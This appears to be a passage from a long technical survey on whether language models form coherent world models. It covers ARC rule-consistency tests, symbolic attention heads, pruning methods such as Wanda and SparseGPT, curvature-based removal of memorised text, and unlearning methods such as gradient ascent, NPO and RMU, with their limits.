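Someone who understands a rule can do more with it than produce the next grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five other uses of each rule: writing a program for it, judging whether new pairs follow it, inventing an example, repairing a faulty example, and working back from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Gemini passed all five other tests on about 58% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On 50 newly written tasks, no model exceeded 8%.

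Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort. Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again each time.

The researchers emphasise that models contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake when using the same rule in another way, the program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. A low rate is expected, because a correct program should almost always disagree with a wrong answer, but it does show that most of the mistakes didn't come from consistently following a slightly different rule.

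A more informative comparison used 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for testing a single use five times. So repetition alone would have exposed most of these failures, and only a small part came from switching to a new use. As with the seating puzzles, much of the apparent incoherence may be due to unreliability.

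Open models are similarly uneven within a single task. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it always had the right rule and made errors at a constant rate, it would need to solve about 86% of all grids to reach 23%, but it solved only 63%. Either the model applies some rules far less reliably than others, or it often uses a rule that covers only some of the cases.

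### How a language model can represent an abstract rule

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the vectors inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples. They measured how often a task's vector was closer to that of a task using the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a task using a different one. Chance is 50%. The score rose from 62% in the first layer to 73% about halfway through the layers, and was still 72% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. The early layers also grouped tasks by grid layout, but this grouping weakened as the score rose. One would expect this if the model were setting aside appearances and keeping the operation, but the researchers did not change the vectors to test whether the model relies on them.

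There is causal evidence for a much simpler kind of rule. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, on prompts containing two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third. A prompt might give "dog lamp dog" and "cup tree cup", then end with "sky boat". The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "sky", whereas under ABB it would be "boat". The words were random, so associations between them didn't help. Llama got 95% of these right.

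The researchers propose that three kinds of attention head do the work, one after another:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* turn words into variables. At the last word of "dog lamp dog", they look back to the matching word and pass on its position in the example, but little about which word it was. "Cup tree cup" therefore gives nearly the same result.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* complete the pattern over the variables. They collect the variables that ended the earlier examples and predict that A comes next.
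3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* turn the variable back into a word. They look up which word plays the part of A in the current example and raise the score of "sky".

To test the first two steps, they compared examples such as "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Both end in "dog", but it stands for A in the first and for B in the second. They ran the model on both patterns and copied the output of one head from the second run into the first. If the head carried only the word, the copy should make no difference. If it carried the variable, the answer should shift from "sky" to "boat". They measured the shift as

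$$s=\big(f(c^*)[y']-f(c^*)[y]\big)-\big(f(c)[y']-f(c)[y]\big)$$

Here *f*(*c*)[*y*] is the score the model gives the answer *y* after the prompt *c*, and *c*\* is the same prompt with the copied output. The original answer is *y* ("sky") and the answer under the other pattern is *y*′ ("boat"). A few heads produced large shifts, and these heads were in the layers and at the words that the proposal predicts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern and swapped the words in the last example.

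They also found that switching off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all of them were off. The model therefore needs the high-scoring heads for the task.

This is abstraction in a fairly strict sense, since the model merges examples that share a pattern and separates those that don't, even if they end in the same word. The variables aren't perfectly abstract, though, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. The task is also tiny compared with an ARC grid, and nobody has shown that the same heads carry out longer reasoning.

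Experiments on small networks suggest when such variables develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, swapped the vectors for A and B, and counted how often the answer flipped. It flipped 98% of the time when any word could be A or B in training, but almost never when each word always had the same role. Both networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test examples. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, training with fixed roles also produced networks that failed when the words switched roles.

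Varied data mattered more than the design of the network. With the same 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Even networks without attention developed similar variables. But the small transformers applied the rule by rotating their vectors, whereas Llama used the second and third kinds of head. The results therefore suggest what encourages abstraction, but not how large models acquired their particular mechanism.

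### A map the model doesn't use

In grid experiments by Lepori and colleagues, models represented a grid of words but mostly failed to apply rules to it. Even continuing a random walk through the grid could be difficult. The open models reliably named a neighbouring word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but they did much worse when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. Their vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. In the rule task, the vectors for the same words reflected the grid less well once the words appeared in the examples of the rule, where the model needed to use the grid.

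Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash applied the rules perfectly when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. When asked what structure lay behind the walk, both models usually, but not always, recognised a grid of the right size. Telling them the grid's size in advance helped with the rule task, but they still made mistakes.

These failures are compatible with the heads in Llama, because a model can be good at abstracting from a short stretch of input and still be bad at reusing a structure it has built up gradually. The Llama heads find a pattern in three neighbouring words and use it to finish another sequence of the same kind. The grid task requires a model to piece together a map from hundreds of moves and then use it for something other than continuing the walk. The orbit network had similar trouble with forces, although it predicted positions almost perfectly.

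### What proofs of open problems settle

By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

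These results rule out the claim that language models only recombine stored passages, because no stored passage contained the proofs. They also make it very unlikely that models rely only on shortcuts tied to familiar wording. A shortcut may often give the right answer to a school math problem, but a single invalid step makes a proof fail. Finding a long new proof requires ignoring many irrelevant facts and keeping track of the relevant ones.

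But the proofs don't show that a single coherent world model underlies the ability. A system can try many approaches until one works, whereas a coherent world model has to be consistent every time. A language model can also write down definitions and intermediate results, as mathematicians do, and look up much of the state in its own text instead of holding it internally. A proof checker examines only the finished argument, not how the system found it. The taxi network trained on shortest routes navigated very well even though its internal map was poor, so a system can get excellent results in one domain without a world model that would support other uses.

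Long proofs can test coherence. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to fill in missing parts of formal proofs. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the main difficulty had become keeping the proof consistent over hundreds of steps, rather than any particular step.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that language models have no proper world models. By a world model he means a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things, such as the board in a chess program. His main example is chess, where ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight and then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to play illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus takes this as evidence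 that models have read the rules and millions of games without combining them into a model of the board, and concludes that "everything that they do is through mimicry".

The best reply to this is that a training goal doesn't determine how the trained system works. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction without making them think about either when they do arithmetic. Even to predict where a line of text will break, Claude represents the number of characters on a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating such curves, rather than just looking up which token usually follows the last one. Marcus also objects that nobody can point to an explicit database inside a language model, but nobody can point to one in a brain either.

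This reply shows that prediction can produce a world model, but evidence from inside networks is more useful for judging whether it has produced a good one. Marcus accepts that the Othello network may have a model of its board, and the random-walk taxi network has an accurate map but still makes illegal turns when it fails to track its position. An illegal chess move could have the same cause, so it doesn't prove that the model never learned how the pieces move.

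Marcus's examples come from models that are long out of date, and the new proofs contradict his claim about mimicry. His complaint that models can state a rule and then break it has held up better. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and its competitors still did this on simple coloured grids, though less often than we would expect if they had no world models at all.

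## What is lost when weights are pruned

In the small addition network, weight decay removed the memorised answers during training and left the rule. Developers of large language models can remove much more after training by pruning, which can delete half of a model's weights. If those weights mostly held details, pruning should make the model worse at recalling facts but leave it able to reason about as well as before. This is partly true, but the damage also depends on which weights are removed and how long an answer the task requires.

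### How pruning chooses weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, each of which connects one input to one output. The simplest pruning rule sets the weights that are smallest in magnitude to zero. This rule ignores the inputs, although a small weight on a large input can affect the output more than a large weight on a small input.

Wanda, a method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), multiplies the two sizes:

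$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\cdot\|x_j\|_2$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of values that input *j* takes over a small sample of text, called the calibration text. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output separately and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each row of the matrix must lose one weight:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.5&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|x_1\|=1,\quad \|x_2\|=10$$

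Pruning by size deletes the weights 0.2 and 0.3. Wanda's scores are 0.9 and 2 in the top row and 0.5 and 3 in the bottom row, so it deletes the weights 0.9 and 0.5 instead. The squared error in the outputs over the calibration text is 2² + 3² = 13 for pruning by size and 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 for Wanda.

*SparseGPT* (2023) tries to minimise this error directly. With *X* for the matrix of calibration inputs and *Ŵ* for the pruned weights, the error is ‖(*W* − *Ŵ*)*X*‖². The method builds on a second-order rule from the early 1990s, which gives the smallest error possible after deleting weight *m* from a row, if the row's other weights may change to compensate:

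$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},\qquad H=XX^{\top}$$

Suppose the two inputs in the example tend to be large together, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. After 0.9 is deleted from the top row, raising 0.2 to 0.272 lowers that row's squared error from 0.81 to 0.29. With more than two inputs, the rule may also pick different weights from Wanda, because deleting the weight on a large input does little harm if other inputs carry the same information. SparseGPT removed 50% to 60% of the weights from two models of about 175 billion weights each in under four and a half hours, with little loss of accuracy.

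None of these rules measures what a weight is used for. Suppose one input equals 1 at each of 10,000 calibration tokens, while another equals 10 at the single token where a rare fact comes up and 0 everywhere else. Their norms are 100 and 10, so Wanda gives a weight on the common input ten times the score of an equal weight on the rare one. Nothing directly protects a fact that never comes up in the calibration text.

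Better calibration text helps only up to a point. *OBC-Prune* (2026) calibrates on reasoning, counting the more important steps more heavily. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model pruned this way still had about 46% accuracy with 70% of its weights removed, but fell below 5% with 80% removed.

### Rare cases and stored facts

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and others looked for images on which pruned and unpruned image classifiers disagreed. Pruning had hardly changed overall accuracy, but the pruned networks did worse mainly on rare kinds of image. The affected images were also harder for people to classify.

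For language models, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, separated facts stored in the weights from information in the prompt. They pruned six models of up to 33 billion weights, mainly with SparseGPT. Some questions came without any supporting text, and others with a passage that contained the answer. In a third set, the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so a model could succeed only by using the prompt. Another task listed numerical examples and required the model to work out the function behind them. For each task, the researchers found how many weights they could delete before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

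| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts, two sets of questions | 30% and 40% |
| Finding the answer in a passage, two sets of questions | 50% and 60% |
| Giving the passage's made-up answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear classifier from examples | 60% |

Copying an answer from a passage is easier than recalling it, which may explain part of the gap. The classifier task is better evidence, because the answer isn't in the prompt. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in models that were small from the start, so it isn't specific to pruning.

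Unlike rules, random facts can't be compressed into fewer bits. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) tested this difference with small GPT-2 networks trained on either random or patterned sequences of numbers. When the researchers stored the weights with less and less precision, the networks lost the random sequences much faster than the patterned ones.

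But a wrong answer after pruning doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to delete half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions in nine languages. They kept only questions that the original model could answer both freely and as multiple choice. The pruned model could still answer 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English as multiple choice, but not freely. In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Across all the questions in a smaller sample, the model's top answer was right 37.8% of the time, down from 46.9% before pruning, but at least one of ten random attempts was right 56.3% of the time, down from 57.0%.

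In one example, the original model dated the discovery of the Azores to "around 1427" and the pruned model to "the 15th century". Jin and colleagues counted only exact matches, so they scored the second answer as an error, although it is only vaguer. Their figures therefore can't distinguish facts that pruning erased from facts the models could still have produced on another attempt.

### Removing layers and weak components

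Instead of deleting scattered weights, pruning can remove whole layers, so the model performs fewer steps of computation. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and others removed blocks of layers that made little change to the vectors passing through them, then briefly retrained the models. Some models lost up to about half their layers before their scores on question-answering benchmarks fell much. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Layers in the second half of a model depend little on one another when they compute the current token, and deeper models seem to spread similar computations over more layers.

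The benchmarks in this work mostly required a choice among given answers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* that such tests can be misleading. They removed eight of Mistral 7B's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. The model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 62.1% to 59.1%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written solutions, fell from 48.4% to zero.

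He et al. found that replacing a single layer with its pruned version hardly changed the direction of the model's vectors, but could change the next-token probabilities a lot. For example, if the two leading tokens have scores of 20 and 19 and no others matter, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Raising the lower score to 20.5 changes them to 38% and 62%. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the scores of a few options once, but to write out a solution it has to choose hundreds of tokens, each based on the text so far. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 1% chance of ruining the solution, only 13% of solutions would survive.

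This can't be the whole explanation, because pruning also damages calculations that need only one token. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from several models and tested them on questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?". Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B made the right first token much less likely. In other models, removing a single layer caused many more unmatched brackets in the code they wrote.

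Retraining restored only part of the lost ability. Llama solved 79.3% of GSM8K problems before several of its layers were removed, and 0.9% afterward. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all its remaining weights on the original model's solutions to similar problems, which raised its score to 51.5%. They don't claim that full recovery is impossible with much more data and computation.

Low-rank reduction changes a weight matrix without deleting individual weights or layers. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple components, each the product of one input direction and one output direction, and keeps only the strongest:

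$$W=\sum_{k} s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}\;\approx\;\sum_{k\le r} s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$$

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that removing the weaker components from selected matrices, a method they call LASER, often improved a model's answers. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) notes that where LASER helped, the full model had often predicted a generic word. After "The museum is in", for example, a model might predict "the", because that often follows "in", when the right continuation is the name of a city. Removing components could weaken this tendency so that the model predicts the city.

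This is the clearest case where deleting parts of a model improved it. But Sharma and colleagues searched for the best layer and amount of reduction for each model and dataset, so the result doesn't mean that weak components are generally useless.

### Reasoning models lose the thread

Models that write long chains of reasoning before answering are a harder test. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on fact questions that need several steps and come without source texts, on the AIME mathematics competition, on logic problems called FOLIO, and on puzzles about when someone could have done something. Scores are percentages:

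| Weights removed | Fact questions (word overlap) | AIME | Logic | Time puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Recall of facts again failed first. But AIME scores collapsed soon afterwards, while the model could still solve most of the logic and time problems, so stored facts are not the only thing lost early. Zhang and colleagues observe that harder tests collapse earlier. AIME solutions are also long, which gives small errors more chances to add up. The figures come from single runs, and AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

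Some of these failures happen after the model has found the answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several reasoning models and gave them maths problems that the unpruned versions had solved. When they deleted 60% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model instead of 50%, the share of responses cut off at the 16,384-token limit rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the cut-off responses already contained the right answer, typically in the first seventh of the text. The model then went back over earlier steps, often in a loop.

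The pruned model could still recognise a good place to stop but had trouble reaching one in its own text, much as the taxi network trained on shortest routes got lost once it left familiar routes. When given the unpruned model's solution, the pruned model assigned a probability above 0.9 to ending its reasoning where the unpruned model had. With 70% of the weights removed, that probability fell to about 0.04.

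Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy lost to pruning comes from the model failing to stop rather than failing to reason. They found a direction that separated finished responses from looping ones, and adding it to the model's vectors raised accuracy. But their results on AIME 2025 limit this conclusion. When half the weights were deleted, raising the token limit to 65,536 cut unfinished responses from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy barely changed. Most of the additional finished responses must therefore have been wrong, which suggests that pruning also damaged the model's reasoning on hard problems.

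In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that pruning added redundant reasoning to problems the model could still solve and left the reasoning incomplete on problems it no longer could. They therefore compared long and short correct solutions to the same problem and pruned the neurons that were more active in the redundant reasoning first. They pruned 20% of a 7-billion-weight model this way and then trained it to be brief. It used 8% to 22% fewer reasoning tokens than the same model after standard pruning and similar training, and its accuracy was within half a point.

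### Separating memorised text by curvature

Ordinary pruning is designed to preserve a layer's outputs. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for parts of the weights that the model uses for only a few pieces of text. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. Earlier studies had found that curvature is high around memorised examples, because even a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation.

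The pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other passage uses, and a curvature of 1 in a direction they all share. The average curvature is then only 0.1 in each unshared direction but still 1 in the shared one. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and keep the computations that many texts share.

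The method works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At a chosen weight matrix *W*, record each input vector *a* and the gradient *g* of the loss at the output.
2. Average the products to get *A* = E[*aa*ᵀ] and *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ], and find the main directions of each, *v*ⱼ with strength *μ*ⱼ and *u*ᵢ with strength *λ*ᵢ.
3. Split the weights into components that each pair an input direction with an output direction:

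$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j,\qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues edited three late feed-forward layers of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word for 48 tokens. Afterwards, it could do so for 3.4%. Other abilities held up much better:

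| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also worked on famous quotations, which were not used to tune it. The model's rate of reciting them exactly fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for a method trained on examples of what to forget. But the model became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8, or about 0.26 bits per token. This is a large loss, slightly more than the gap Greene measured on news articles between Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion weights.

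The damage was quite specific to arithmetic. In one problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word up to "20 + 80 + 160", then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Average curvature measures how much a component matters across the sampled text, not how general it is. A general method for addition would have low average curvature if most of the text contained no sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the deleted directions could hold either a precise mechanism, like the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark found, or narrow rules, like the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found. Frequency also mattered for facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries'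 largest cities, which the researchers expect to be much more common in training text.

They also warn that the memorised text would probably resurface after further training. The edit affects memorised material in bulk. A follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), notes that this kind of editing can't delete individual pieces of information.

### A small model without the encyclopedia

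Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a model that keeps the ability to think but remembers far fewer facts. In a July 2024 post quoted by Willison (2024), Karpathy argues that current models are so large because training makes them memorise the internet, including the hashes of common numbers. Examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, so a model can't learn to think without also learning much of that knowledge. Karpathy suggests using large models to rewrite the text into better training data, training new models on it, and repeating the process. This could eventually make even a model the size of GPT-2, which had at most 1.5 billion weights, very capable by 2024 standards, though it might not remember all its chemistry.

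The results on prompts show that models can often still use a source text after losing facts, so a small model could look up what it doesn't know. But it would need enough knowledge to recognise what to look up and to judge what it finds.

A stronger objection is that knowledge and reasoning also share weights. Deleting the components used for recitation damaged arithmetic, and AIME scores collapsed soon after factual recall did. Cutting facts out of an existing model is therefore unlikely to produce Karpathy's model. The objection is weaker against his actual plan to train a new model on different data, because a model that never had to memorise the internet might not use the same weights for both knowledge and reasoning.

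### Coherence after pruning

A pruned model may keep its benchmark scores even if its world model has become less coherent, because the benchmarks don't measure that coherence. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in its tests, which checked only final answers. A pruned model could reach the right answer through worse reasoning, or reason coherently and then get the last step wrong.

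Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared the internal features of three small models before and after pruning. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one dictionary on the original model and another on the pruned one, then counted how many features had a close match. Rare features survived best. In Gemma 3 1B with the smallest 30% of its weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth.

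This seems to contradict the findings on rare images and facts, but the method may exaggerate the survival of rare features. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features. Matches between the original and pruned models were far more common, perhaps because both dictionaries started from the same values. A feature that is rarely active gets little training, so it could match because it had hardly changed from its starting values. Borobia and colleagues also found that the surviving features affected the models' outputs no more than the lost ones did.

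Other studies come closer to testing a world model but don't test its structure. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the vectors of pruned models, and found that the probes' accuracy depended on the pruning method. This tests one property of a statement, but not the rules that connect one situation to another. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) pruned a model that guides a robot through buildings. The robot's success rate fell from 43% to zero, and it took longer paths that ended farther from the goal. A repair method restored the success rate to 44%. Since the researchers measured only the robot's behaviour, the pruned model may have lost its representation of the surroundings or only the ability to act on it.

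No study appears to have found a map or a board in a network, pruned the network and checked whether it was still there. The taxi network trained on random walks would suit such a test, because researchers already know how to find its intersections and streets. Probes could show whether the streets survive pruning, and changing the taxi's encoded position could show whether its moves still depend on that position. Comparing the network's answers after two different routes to the same corner would test whether they still agree. These tests could well give different results. For example, pruning could weaken the network's position signal but leave the map intact.

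## Whether a model can forget one thing coherently

Unlearning and knowledge editing, unlike pruning, target one particular thing, such as a private person's details or an outdated fact. They therefore offer a direct test of a world model, because changing one fact should change every answer that depends on it and no others.

### One changed birthplace

Imagine a novelist, Ilse Varga, who was born in Graz, wrote *The Salt Road* and has a twin brother, Emil. An engineer edits a model's weights so that it gives her birthplace as Porto. A coherent model would then answer as follows:

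| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| In which country was Varga born? | Austria | Portugal |
| Which river runs through her birthplace? | Mur | Douro |
| Where was the author of *The Salt Road* born? | Graz | Porto |
| On which continent was she born? | Europe | Europe |
| Who is her twin brother? | Emil | Emil |
| In which country is Graz? | Austria | Austria |

Emil's birthplace is a harder case. Twins are nearly always born in the same city, so his birthplace should probably change too, but the edit doesn't strictly require it. Varga's citizenship and first language could also change or stay the same, since birthplace often predicts them but doesn't determine them. There may be several coherent ways to revise these facts to fit the edit, and the model has to end up with one of them.

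A model that forgets the birthplace instead of replacing it can still infer where she was probably born if it retains the facts that Emil is her twin and that he was born in Graz. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the remaining facts still imply the forgotten one, and "deep" if they don't.

### Three ways to unlearn

Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one trained from scratch without the unwanted text, but retraining a large language model for every deletion is far too expensive. Splitting the training data so that each deletion affects only one part is also too expensive at this scale, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Most methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, using a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set of examples to keep.

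Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set *F*. If *π*_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after question *x*, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The method also pushes down an answer that is already very unlikely about as hard as one that is still likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) found that the model soon drifts so far from its starting point that it produces gibberish.

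Their alternative, negative preference optimisation or NPO, compares the current probability with the original model's, *π*_ref:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight of 2*π*_θ^β / (*π*_θ^β + *π*_ref^β). With *β* = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.2 once the answer's probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value, and 0.02 once it has fallen to a ninety-ninth. NPO therefore makes smaller updates for answers that the model has already stopped giving. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number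 under NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's vectors instead of its answers. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, training pushes the vectors for the forget set towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for the retain set *R* close to their original values. With *h* for the vector at a chosen layer, the loss has the form

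$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here *u* is a random direction, *c* sets the length of the target vector, and *α* sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. Researchers often add a similar second term to gradient ascent and NPO, the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate weight on this term improved both forgetting and general ability, perhaps because it preserves normal sentences while the other term removes the facts in them. Too much weight made forgetting worse.

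### Invented authors

Checking whether a model has forgotten a real person is hard because no one knows everything its training text contained. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned a reference model on only the remaining authors.

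The benchmark measures forgetting by how much a model prefers a correct answer to wrong ones. For each question, it computes the truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, and the test's *p*-value is the "forget quality". A high value means the test doesn't detect a difference between the two sets of ratios.

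Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and training on answers such as "I do not know". None produced a model that was both useful and hard to distinguish from the reference model. One unlearned model described an author's plans as a series "behind running running running". When gradient ascent with a retain term removed ten invented authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated most, those about real authors less, and general knowledge hardly at all. The damage spread mainly to similar content, although none of those facts depended on the ones removed.

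NPO with a retain term was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that passed the usual threshold of 0.05 when forgetting 20 authors while largely preserving the model's usefulness. With more weight on the retain term, it passed even for 90% of the authors.

Passing means only that the test found no clear difference, and the test is less sensitive for small forget sets. With the 40 questions about two authors, the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions has to reach about 0.30 to be significant, but with 300 questions a gap of 0.11 is enough. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model could infer a forgotten answer from what it still knows, because its questions are directly about each author.

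### Removed or only suppressed

As with pruning, a wrong answer after unlearning doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested unlearning by gradient ascent, by RMU and by training on false facts. After every method that left its other abilities intact, the model could regain at least 88% of its original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, so these methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

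Later work found that forgotten content can come back by accident. In the *BLUR* (2025) tests, fine-tuning on harmless text partly undid unlearning, even when the text was only loosely related to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) confirms this effect but disputes that a shared topic is the main reason for it.

Storing the weights less precisely, as developers often do to save memory, can also bring back unlearned content. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported this effect, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains it by rounding. If weights are stored in steps of 0.01, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.312 to 0.314 rounds to 0.31 both before and after the change. Many unlearning methods make only changes this small, to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

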